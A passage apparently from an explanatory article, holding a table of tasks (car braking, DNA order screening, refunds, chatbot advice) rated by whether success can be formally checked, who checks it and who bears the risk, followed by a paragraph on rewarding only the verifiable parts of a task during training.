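| Car that brakes in time | for stopping, yes | engineers, by testing brakes on many surfaces | passengers and other road users |
| DNA orders checked against a list | for the list, yes; for harm, no | biologists, for known pathogens | the public |
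| Refund decisions | no, "unused" is open to dispute | staff who inspect the goods | the shop or the customer |
| Harmless advice from a chatbot | no | nobody, in most conversations | the user |

A trainer can still reward the parts of a task that pass. A chatbot's developer could prove that the software around the model never sends out a stored card number, and a car maker could reward smooth driving only within limits that its engineers have tested on ice. Human judges or grading models would still have to assess whether the chatbot's advice is good.
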